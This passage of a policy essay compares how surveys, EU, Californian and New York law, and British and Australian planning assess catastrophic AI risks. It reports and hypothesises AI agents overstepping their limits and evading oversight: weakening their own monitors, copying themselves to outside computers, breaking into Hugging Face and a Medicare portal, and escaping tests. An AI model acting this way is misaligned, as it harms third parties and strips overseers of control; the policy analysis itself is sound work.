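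The survey is more useful for comparing a future with few new precautions to one with "pragmatic mitigations", which are practical, cost-effective measures to reduce the risks. With these measures, the average estimate stayed above 10% for only five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. For competition between AI developers or states, the estimate fell from 16.6% to 10% or less. The panel apparently thought these measures would reduce this risk a good deal, which a ranking by likelihood alone would not have shown.

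On the website for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers argue that most established rules for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. In the paper, they more cautiously call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and describe the results as summaries of belief. The survey is good evidence that many specialists consider a wide range of AI risks serious, but its definitions are too loose to help decide how much to spend on reducing any of them.

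### Are some probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster. They accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of this danger, it may be too late to act. But they argue that governments have to set priorities and, for example, don't spend much on preparing for an alien invasion.

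Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should use a probability only if the forecaster can justify it. An insurer can point to thousands of similar accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or theory, so their estimates are personal judgements, which look like measurements when expressed as numbers.

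The epidemic forecasts show why a small probability is hard to check. The chance of a century without such an epidemic is 74% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 22% if it is 1.5%. A century without one would therefore be only moderate evidence for the lower figure, and AI and biology would have changed greatly by then. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to record that the forecast had been too low.

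Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on such events can still help policy-makers. Hickman argued that numbers let people see who consistently predicts AI progress well and can complement scenario planning.

Parry and colleagues' results allow a small test of this idea. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. After seeing the trial's results, they lowered their median to 0.10%. This is some reason to prefer the lower figures, but the group was small, and skill at predicting an eight-week trial may not extend to predicting rare disasters.

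Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown they can estimate the chance of extinction from AI well enough to base an expensive policy on it. Their objection is much weaker for the individual steps of an attack, since researchers can measure how many people click on a phishing email or how many novices complete a laboratory task. Unreliable estimates also do not justify ignoring a danger, because a government that does nothing is also guessing that the risk is small.

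How much this matters depends on what a measure costs, as with OpenAI's precautions for Astra. A government could adopt cheap DNA screening whether the risk of catastrophe was 0.1% or 10%, but it would need a much better estimate to justify a long halt to AI development.

### Using acceptable risk to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a way to use rough estimates without relying on them completely. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. In US aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

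AI developers set capability thresholds instead, because testing what a model does is easier than estimating the harm it will cause. Koessler and colleagues propose using risk estimates to set these thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how AI could cause the harm, and then work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The company would use that level as its capability threshold for everyday decisions.

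The forecasts by Parry and colleagues are detailed enough to try this out. Participants were asked to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer AI models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was about 0.3% a year if 5% of novices with AI completed the three tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. If a government set the limit at 0.5% a year, and the risk rose in a straight line between the first two estimates, the threshold would be a success rate of about 15%. A developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards if novices using its model succeeded more often than that.

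The calculation also shows why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A forecaster who thinks the risk is already 1% would say the world is over the limit even without further progress in AI. One who thinks it is 0.005% might set the capability threshold far higher, or see no need for one.

Even so, a stated risk limit has advantages over a capability threshold chosen by intuition. The same limit can apply to biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company doesn't accidentally accept much more danger in one field than in the other. It also stops a company from deciding how much risk is acceptable after seeing the test results, although the company could still produce an artificially low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, but they encourage companies to start experimenting.

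Developers have made more progress on modelling risks than on setting limits. In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues found that companies' cyber thresholds generally had no explicit probabilities and often used undefined terms such as "meaningful" help. The few numbers they found mostly described capabilities or the size of a harm. Magic, a smaller developer, used a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks as a threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework had proposed a threshold of doubling attackers' productivity, but the company later dropped it.

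Anthropic's August Risk Report went further by giving rough likelihoods for a biological attack, and EU guidance now asks developers to model systemic risks. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a numerical limit on risk, so neither the companies nor outsiders can use a better estimate to show whether a model is safe enough to release.

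## Which scenarios EU and US state law requires developers to assess

Lawmakers do not require developers to set a numerical limit on risk. California and New York set numerical thresholds for how severe a catastrophe must be, but not for how likely it must be. The European Union asks developers to estimate likelihood but lets them express the estimate in words.

### The EU's five steps

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose a "systemic risk", meaning one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to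 their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Step | What the developer does | Where likelihood comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists the model's systemic risks, including four that always count | Not needed for those four |
| Write scenarios | Describes how each risk might come about, in "appropriate" number and detail | No stated role |
| Model | Traces the pathways from the model to the harm | No stated role |
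| Estimate | Judges the probability and severity of the harm | Required, in numbers or words |
| Compare | Checks the result against criteria set in advance, with a safety margin | Criteria may include risk estimates |

Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They cannot drop one because it seems unlikely or hard to measure. Signatories must assess manipulation, for example, even though OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed about whether to track it under their own policies.

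Developers must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. When it is unclear whether a risk belongs on the list, signatories agree to consider both the probability and the severity of harm. Missing data is not a reason to leave a risk out. For risks that science cannot yet fully assess, signatories accept the precautionary principle and agree to consider where AI research and use are heading.

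A developer without a numerical estimate it can defend can complete the fourth step by rating a risk "unlikely" with "high" impact. This keeps the scenario in the assessment, but "unlikely" is too vague to compare with a break-even probability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the results of the modelling should also shape the tests the developer runs on its model.

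The final comparison depends mainly on what the model can do. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria only for risks outside the four. The safety margin must allow for error and take into account how accurate similar assessments have been, so problems that Anthropic noticed late would be relevant evidence. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead. But because each company writes its own criteria, a lenient one could follow every step and still accept a great deal of danger.

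Developers must also report to the EU's AI Office how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the model at its full capability. The British pandemic assessments lacked such a comparison. Under the Code, developers make this comparison after choosing their scenarios, so it affects what they do about a risk more than whether they list it.

### California's "foreseeable and material" risk

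The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must manage "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that their work on such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

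- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

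These harm limits are far lower than those in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Act is much less exact about likelihood than about harm, since it doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". A risk might be material because of its likelihood, its severity, or a combination of the two.

California's definition also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. These exclusions resemble OpenAI's "net new" test. They depend on whether the model adds to the danger, though, not on whether a safeguard would remove much of it.

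Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors and manage dangers from models they use internally. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

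None of this requires developers to estimate probabilities or assess a particular set of scenarios. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly requires specific tests. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The Act doesn't forbid the release of a model whose risks are too high. A developer can therefore be penalized more easily for breaking an ambitious promise than for making a modest one, which gives it a reason to keep its published list of scenarios short.

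### New York's version

According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed New York's law in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, which does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines catastrophic risk the same way SB 53 does.

The California and New York laws differ mostly in how the state supervises developers. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail" and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations in New York can cost up to $3 million each. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules and consider asking for more information, so it could in principle ask developers to explain which scenarios they left out. Illinois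 has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's legislature first passed a different test. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a developer could not release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Harm from human misuse counted only if the misuse was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

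That text therefore required a scenario to pass two tests, one of likelihood and one of what the developer could do. Suppose a model raises the annual chance of a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%. That adds 20 expected deaths a year, and a cheap filter might prevent most of them. Yet an attack with a 0.3% chance is hardly a "probable consequence" in the ordinary sense, so the developer could have argued that the harm did not count. Dropping the word "probable" made the text better suited to rare disasters. But the amendment also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the question of whether the developer could have prevented the harm, both of which were worth keeping.

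### One scenario under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer lets AI agents run its servers and write most of its code. Over several months, the agents weaken the systems that monitor them. One agent then copies itself to outside computers and attacks a hospital network, and 200 patients die. Experts put the annual chance of this at between one in a million and 5%, and none can justify their estimate.

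| Question | EU Code | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer assess it? | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, if "foreseeable and material" | Same as California |
| What if nobody can give a number? | Describe the likelihood in words | The law asks for no estimate | Same, unless the state writes further rules |
| Can the developer go ahead? | Only if it judges the risk acceptable | Yes, if its own framework allows it | Same as California |
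| What if many small incidents do the damage? | Still covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Under the Code, the developer would probably replace the missing probability with a question about capability, such as whether its agents can reliably evade monitoring. If tests could not show that the agents were safely below that level of capability, the developer would have to add safeguards, such as removing the agents' permission to change the monitors. It would have to do this even if the experts still disagreed about the probability.

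In California, whether a developer must assess the scenario depends on what "material" means. The 200 deaths are well above the harm threshold. A developer that believed the lowest estimate could still argue that a one-in-a-million risk is not material, but a developer that believed the highest estimate could not.

The last row of the table concerns how the damage occurs. If the agent carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $5 million each, the total loss would be $5 billion, but no single theft would come near $1 billion. California would require the developer to assess this scenario only if it treated the thefts as one incident. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates sudden from gradual loss of control and notes that developers' capability tests typically cover the sudden kind. The "single incident" rule gives developers little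 reason to test for the gradual kind. But it makes the law easier to apply, because adding up small harms across an economy would require deciding which of them the model caused.

### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European requirements. It takes the "foreseeable and material" test and the harm thresholds from California, and its four risk categories match the EU's compulsory list. It mentions "greater than 50 fatalities" but leaves out serious injuries, which the Californian definition includes. An incident with 40 deaths and 100 serious injuries would exceed the legal threshold but not OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI presents that figure as one example of severe harm.

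OpenAI states that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four categories, but the framework contains three tiers of capability for each of these categories and no probabilities. For loss of control, a model reaches the middle tier when it performs about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Like Anthropic, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

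OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and thinks monitoring models after release may address it better than testing them beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which people run over months with models already on the market. But the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, and an estimate of probability and severity for each. The public framework appears to fall short of this, though it is only a summary of the document OpenAI prepares for the EU.

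There is a similar gap between listing and assessing the risk from nuclear weapons. They fall into one of the compulsory categories, but OpenAI builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. The law put manipulation and nuclear weapons back on OpenAI's list without providing a way to measure either risk, but the company now has to explain publicly what it does about them.

### Is foreseeability a good legal test?

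The best argument for a foreseeability test is that it doesn't require a probability. A scenario with a credible path to harm can qualify even if experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Judges also know the test from negligence cases, and what counts as foreseeable changes as people learn more. Before 2026, a developer might have called it far-fetched that a model under test would break into another company, but no developer can say that after the attack on Hugging Face.

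If the test depends on what a particular company knew, a company could avoid duties by not investigating. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a competent developer would have known. SB 53 doesn't specify which standard applies, but it protects employees who report certain catastrophic dangers. Courts may also apply the test too strictly in hindsight. After a disaster, the path to it looks obvious, and a court may blame a developer for missing one scenario among thousands that seemed equally credible at the time.

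A developer also can't decide how to divide its effort by foreseeability alone. Ten thousand scenarios may be foreseeable, and a developer that gave each the same attention would assess none of them well. It still needs rough probabilities and some idea of what its safeguards would achieve.

A fixed list of dangers avoids arguments over whether a developer should have foreseen the ones on it, but someone has to keep it up to date. The EU combines a short compulsory list with a wider search, much as nuclear regulators do, and this seems better than either alone. The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which is a modest safeguard against dangers that nobody has foreseen. California's definition has no equivalent.

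### What the 2026 incidents exposed

SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the Act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm must result from a catastrophic risk, which has a billion-dollar threshold for property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody can easily fail to meet any of these criteria, even if it is the best available warning of something worse.

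After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 already requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, starting by January 2027. The review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not which harms count as catastrophic.

In a dispute under California's AI safety law, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, a developer's duty to follow its own framework could legally require it to assess the scenarios it chose voluntarily.

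In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questioned whether the AI Act covers such escapes, since it exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

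Signatories to the Code agree that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the research exemption covers escapes during testing, the Commission may be unable to penalise a developer that ignored that risk. California's definition includes harm during development, but only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An escape during testing that causes less harm could then fall outside both laws.

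## Government planning for AI emergencies

California, New York and the EU mostly regulate what developers assess and report. A government that learns of an escaped AI agent also needs to know who would trace it, who could order a cloud company to shut the agent down, and who would warn the hospitals it might attack. No government can rehearse every such emergency. The British government has so far planned for AI mainly as a long-term problem that makes other emergencies worse.

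### AI as a chronic risk

The UK's National Risk Register scores acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks, but the government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department covered loss of control in a separate AI Risk Register. The edition published that July still classified AI as a chronic risk.

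The UK government gives each acute risk a reasonable worst-case scenario, a likelihood and an impact score, but does none of this for chronic risks. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, using workshops about possible futures and maps of how risks affect one another. Officials chose these methods because they consider probabilistic assessments "less effective" for lasting, system-wide problems. The chapter on AI discusses biased decisions, job losses, disinformation and an international arms race. It links AI to two kinds of acute risk, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but has no scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer's control.

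The classification also affects what the government checks. Officials turn the worst-case scenarios into planning assumptions, then use an internal exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, to check how ready the government is to meet them. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, describes sessions on all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, for the first time, a dedicated team to challenge the findings. But a danger without a worst-case scenario adds nothing to the planning assumptions, so the exercise is unlikely to find a gap that only that danger would expose.

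AI enters the register indirectly. According to the UK Government's guide to the 2026 edition, departments must show at every update how chronic risks worsen the acute risks they are responsible for. A department can therefore raise its estimate of the likelihood of a cyberattack because AI has made attacks faster and easier. This approach works when AI strengthens a familiar threat, but less well when the AI system is itself the source of the emergency.

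### What the Medicare breach would have tested

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government did not find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The British guide defines acute risks as discrete, time-bound events that need a sudden emergency response. The Medicare breach and the break-in at Hugging Face by another OpenAI model were both discrete events. They show that an AI system can cause a sudden event, a possibility that is left out when AI is described as a gradual pressure. Neither did enough damage to belong in a national register, so they don't prove that the UK has misjudged the size of the risk.

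If a similar agent disabled a British hospital network, existing plans for cyberattacks would help staff divert patients and restore computers. But they might not specify who contacts the developer, who looks for other copies of the agent, or who can make a foreign cloud company switch those copies off. Britain's influenza plans had a similar gap before Covid-19.

The government could call AI a chronic risk and also give loss of control its own acute entry, just as it treats climate change as chronic but lists heatwaves and floods as acute risks. The best reason for the chronic label is that AI's effects are too varied for one scenario to represent. The separate AI Risk Register already contains scenarios suitable for an acute entry. Jarvis did not say whether the government uses them in its planning assumptions, which matters more than which document they appear in.

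### Does a likelihood floor keep AI out?

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation for the gap: the British assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. Official documents support only part of this explanation.

The 2019 method set that minimum for most non-malicious risks. The 2026 guide doesn't mention one, although the full method behind the classified assessment may still include it. The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks, and officials assess the others over five years.

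A floor that low would exclude very little. The 0.3% a year that biosecurity experts gave for a large human-caused epidemic is 300 times the floor. An official could leave out an AI emergency on these grounds only by judging it extraordinarily unlikely. The decision to treat AI as a chronic risk explains its absence much better.

The time limits could still affect how high an AI risk ranks. The guide gives cyberattacks as an example of a malicious risk, but an AI agent might break into a computer without any human intending harm. If such an emergency has a 10% chance of happening over five years, and the risk is the same every year, it has about a 4% chance over two years. Officials would put it in the 5–25% band if they called it non-malicious and used the five-year period, or in the 1–5% band if they called it malicious and used the two-year period. They would need to decide which period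 applies before comparing it with other risks.

### An Australian test of the British method

Australia has no national risk assessment, so in 2025 the charity Good Ancestors applied the British method to AI. It asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats. The experts judged how likely each threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm could be, and whether current government measures were adequate. Moderate harm started at about nine deaths or A$20 million in losses.

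Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, reports the results. "High impact" here means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in losses a year.

| Threat | Experts who thought moderate harm likely (a chance of 55% or more) | Experts who expected a high impact if it happened | Experts who called current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that fail at a task or fabricate results | 71% | 48% | 78% |
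| AI agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download and alter | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| AI that gives people access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

A planner who ranked the threats by likelihood would put unreliable agents first and loss of control last. Ranking by severity gives a very different order. More than half the experts thought loss of control could be catastrophic, meaning over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses. Yet the experts' top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which was neither the most likely threat nor the one most often rated catastrophic. They apparently weighed several considerations at once, as a sensible planner would.

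*AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the researchers' article in The Strategist, puts the chance of loss of control at 10–20% over five years and calls the risk comparable to a pandemic in the British assessment. This comparison is weak because the British likelihood applies to a particular severe pandemic in which half the population falls ill, while the Australian one applies to any loss of control that does at least moderate harm. If the chance of at least moderate harm were 15% and one such event in ten became catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1.5%. Two risks labelled "catastrophic" can also differ greatly in size, because that category starts at 1,000 deaths and the UK's 2022 pandemic scenario had about 840,000.

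The advocacy setting is another reason for caution. Good Ancestors campaigns for AI regulation, and Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) used the findings to argue for an Australian AI Act. A panel of 64 people can show that many specialists are worried, but it can't establish national probabilities, especially if people who already favoured regulation were more willing to take part.

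The question about current measures is the most useful part of the study because it moves from how bad a threat is to what the government can do about it. But the answer "inadequate" doesn't identify which measure is missing or how much harm that measure would prevent.

Good Ancestors illustrated the threat of agents exceeding their authority with a hypothetical agent that breaks into confidential databases while doing market research. Less than a year later, an agent broke into the Medicare portal. The example was well chosen, but the breach doesn't show that the likelihood estimates were right, because its direct effects were minor.

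The government adopted only one of the charity's two main recommendations. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, included an AI safety institute (University of Sydney, *Australia's national AI plan released*, 2025). But the plan left out the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that ministers had previously proposed, according to the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'*.

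### RAND's advice to plan for the hard cases

In an April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should spend less time on such estimates. They want agencies to add "plausible, consequential, and challenging" scenarios, including some in which very capable AI arrives soon, to their ordinary contingency planning.

They still see a use for forecasts, and argue that trends in computing power and investment can guide near-term decisions. They also want different policies to be based on different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do and whether this helps attackers more than defenders. Programmes for displaced workers can wait for changes in the labour market, except those that take years to set up.

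This advice is useful to a government that plans only for comfortable futures, but thousands of AI scenarios could meet all three criteria. Officials with time to study ten would still need a way to choose. Sarma and colleagues prefer scenarios that nobody has prepared for, which helps, but an agency can't tell where it is underprepared until it has compared the scenarios with its capabilities.

### Rating capabilities against scenarios

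Mengesha and colleagues propose making that comparison with capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners have used for decades. Planners ask what a government must be able to do across many scenarios, instead of writing a plan for the most likely one. Their method adapts robust decision making, using expert ratings in place of a computer model.

They start with a library of scenarios in four classes. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions, called axes, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

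| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI been improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have the authority to use AI this way? | Does AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have the authority to use AI this way? | Do only a few people have the AI capability? |
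| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few people have the AI capability? | Does AI act without human approval? |

In biology, one combination might be a terrorist using a model that anyone can download, and another might be an authorised laboratory that causes an outbreak by accident. The researchers aim to make the scenarios as different as possible, whatever their likelihood. If several scenarios fit one combination, they choose the most severe. Four classes would give 32 scenarios if every combination had one, but the paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

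They then list 65 things a government might need to do, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
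- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

The rater also scores effectiveness and externalities from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities are side effects, which range from financial and operational costs alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger.

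Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and one possible response is to cut off those computers. This response is clearly applicable, but it may not be deployable, because a government that has never arranged this with cloud companies could spend days finding the right people and legal powers. It might be very effective, but it could also have serious side effects if hospitals use the same computers. The government can see that the arrangements are missing without estimating how likely the escape is.

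### Five rules for choosing capabilities

A government can turn the ratings into priorities in several ways. Mengesha and colleagues test five rules, each based on the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Rule | A scenario counts in a capability's favour if the capability |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applies, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
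| Do-no-harm | Helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | Helps at least partly and has no substitute in a scenario that threatens human existence |

So far the team's own members have rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in a similar order, and nearly all put mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries first. If this held in a full study, a government could begin preparing before its ministers agreed on how likely each scenario was or how much risk to accept.

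The result was different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Containment can end certain crises, while coordination helps a little in almost every scenario.

The agreement among the other rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because there is little data and because rules that share most of their conditions tend to agree. Any case that passes the do-no-harm rule also passes the no-regret rule, and any case that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing rule. Mengesha and colleagues say they hold the specific ranking "lightly", and they do not claim that their scenarios or ratings are representative.

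Another result makes any ranking of separate capabilities harder to use. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. A government that bought only the top three would still fail in such a scenario. It would need the whole set, or a cheaper set that stops the crisis earlier. Biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities, so preparing one at a time makes more sense there.

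The pilot also suggests that preparation is most urgent for loss of control and concentration of power. The gap between the capabilities that scenarios required and those a government could improvise was 62% for the first and 57% for the second, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. This pattern is plausible because health and cybersecurity agencies already exist and could take on some of the work, but the percentages come from a few people's judgements about things that governments have mostly never tried.

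The ratings also leave out what each capability would cost to build. A list of emergency contacts and a national system for shutting down cloud computers could get the same score, although one might cost thousands of pounds and the other billions. The method therefore produces a shortlist, and a government still needs rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on the expensive items. Mengesha and colleagues' first recommendations avoid this problem because they cost little. Governments would name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check, before a crisis begins, whether officials have working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators.

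An earlier paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), proposed a way to build those relationships. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in a shared set of scenarios, and a public authority would look for gaps and conflicts. In one scenario, a model copies itself outside its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Companies could lose a financial bond if they failed to act as promised. They might resist such detailed commitments, but even a simple exchange of plans could reveal that two organisations each expected the other to act first.

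### How a list of scenarios hides a weighting

Even when every scenario counts equally, the result depends on which scenarios are on the list. In the 2000s the US government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues cite this as a case where the choice of scenarios skewed the capabilities towards one kind of threat.

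Under equal weighting, a capability that helped only in the 12 terrorism scenarios would score 80%, and one that helped only in the other three would score 20%. If terrorism accounted for just a tenth of the harm the country could expect from emergencies, the second capability should rank higher. Adding more versions of the same attack would raise the first capability's score further, even though an attack would be no more likely. Equal weighting caused the same problem with the IPCC's emission scenarios.

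Mengesha and colleagues accept that leaving out weights makes the composition of the library "the implicit weighting", but they are reluctant to add explicit weights because that would bring back the predictions they want to avoid. Choosing the axes in advance lets other people see and criticise the choice, but it doesn't remove the weighting. Seven scenarios, about a quarter of the library, threaten human existence, and the rule of preferring the more severe scenario increases that share.

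A government could instead work out how large the weights would have to be to change its decision. Suppose a library has 8 loss-of-control scenarios and 24 others. With equal weights, a power to shut down cloud computers scores 25%, because it helps in all 8 loss-of-control scenarios and none of the others. A lead agency scores 50%, because it helps in half of each group. The shutdown power moves ahead only if each loss-of-control scenario counts more than three times as much as each of the others. Ministers can then discuss whether loss of control is that much more likely or damaging, which is easier than estimating the exact probability of all 32 scenarios.

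### Checking the library against the government's own futures

In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five ways the world might look by the end of the decade, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues consider the exercise a useful step, but point out that it doesn't identify what the government would need to be able to do in each scenario.

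They checked their library of crises against the five worlds and found that every crisis could happen in at least two. They fairly conclude that the government can't dismiss these crises as outside its range of expectations. But they go too far in calling the resulting capabilities "no-regret", because most of the crises couldn't happen in the Slow Burn world. If that world arrived, a government that had spent heavily on preparing for them would regret much of the spending. How much it should risk therefore depends partly on how likely Slow Burn is.

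Canada's official method uses likelihood and capabilities together. Under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, officials write scenarios, estimate the probability and severity of the consequences, and then use capability-based planning to decide what to do about them. In the United States, communities have used a standard process to assess threats and hazards since 2012. WaterISAC, a security information network for water utilities, describes a national version that identifies the most challenging threats and hazards and the capabilities needed to manage them.

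The UK has most of what it needs for a similar process. Mengesha and colleagues see the National Capabilities Assessment as the natural place to test readiness for AI crises, but it can do so only if the planning assumptions include AI scenarios. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method behind the national assessment, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to introduce changes from 2027. Officials could use that review to add two or three AI emergencies that require capabilities missing from the current list of 23. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for identifying those capabilities across departments, so the government would first have to give someone that job.

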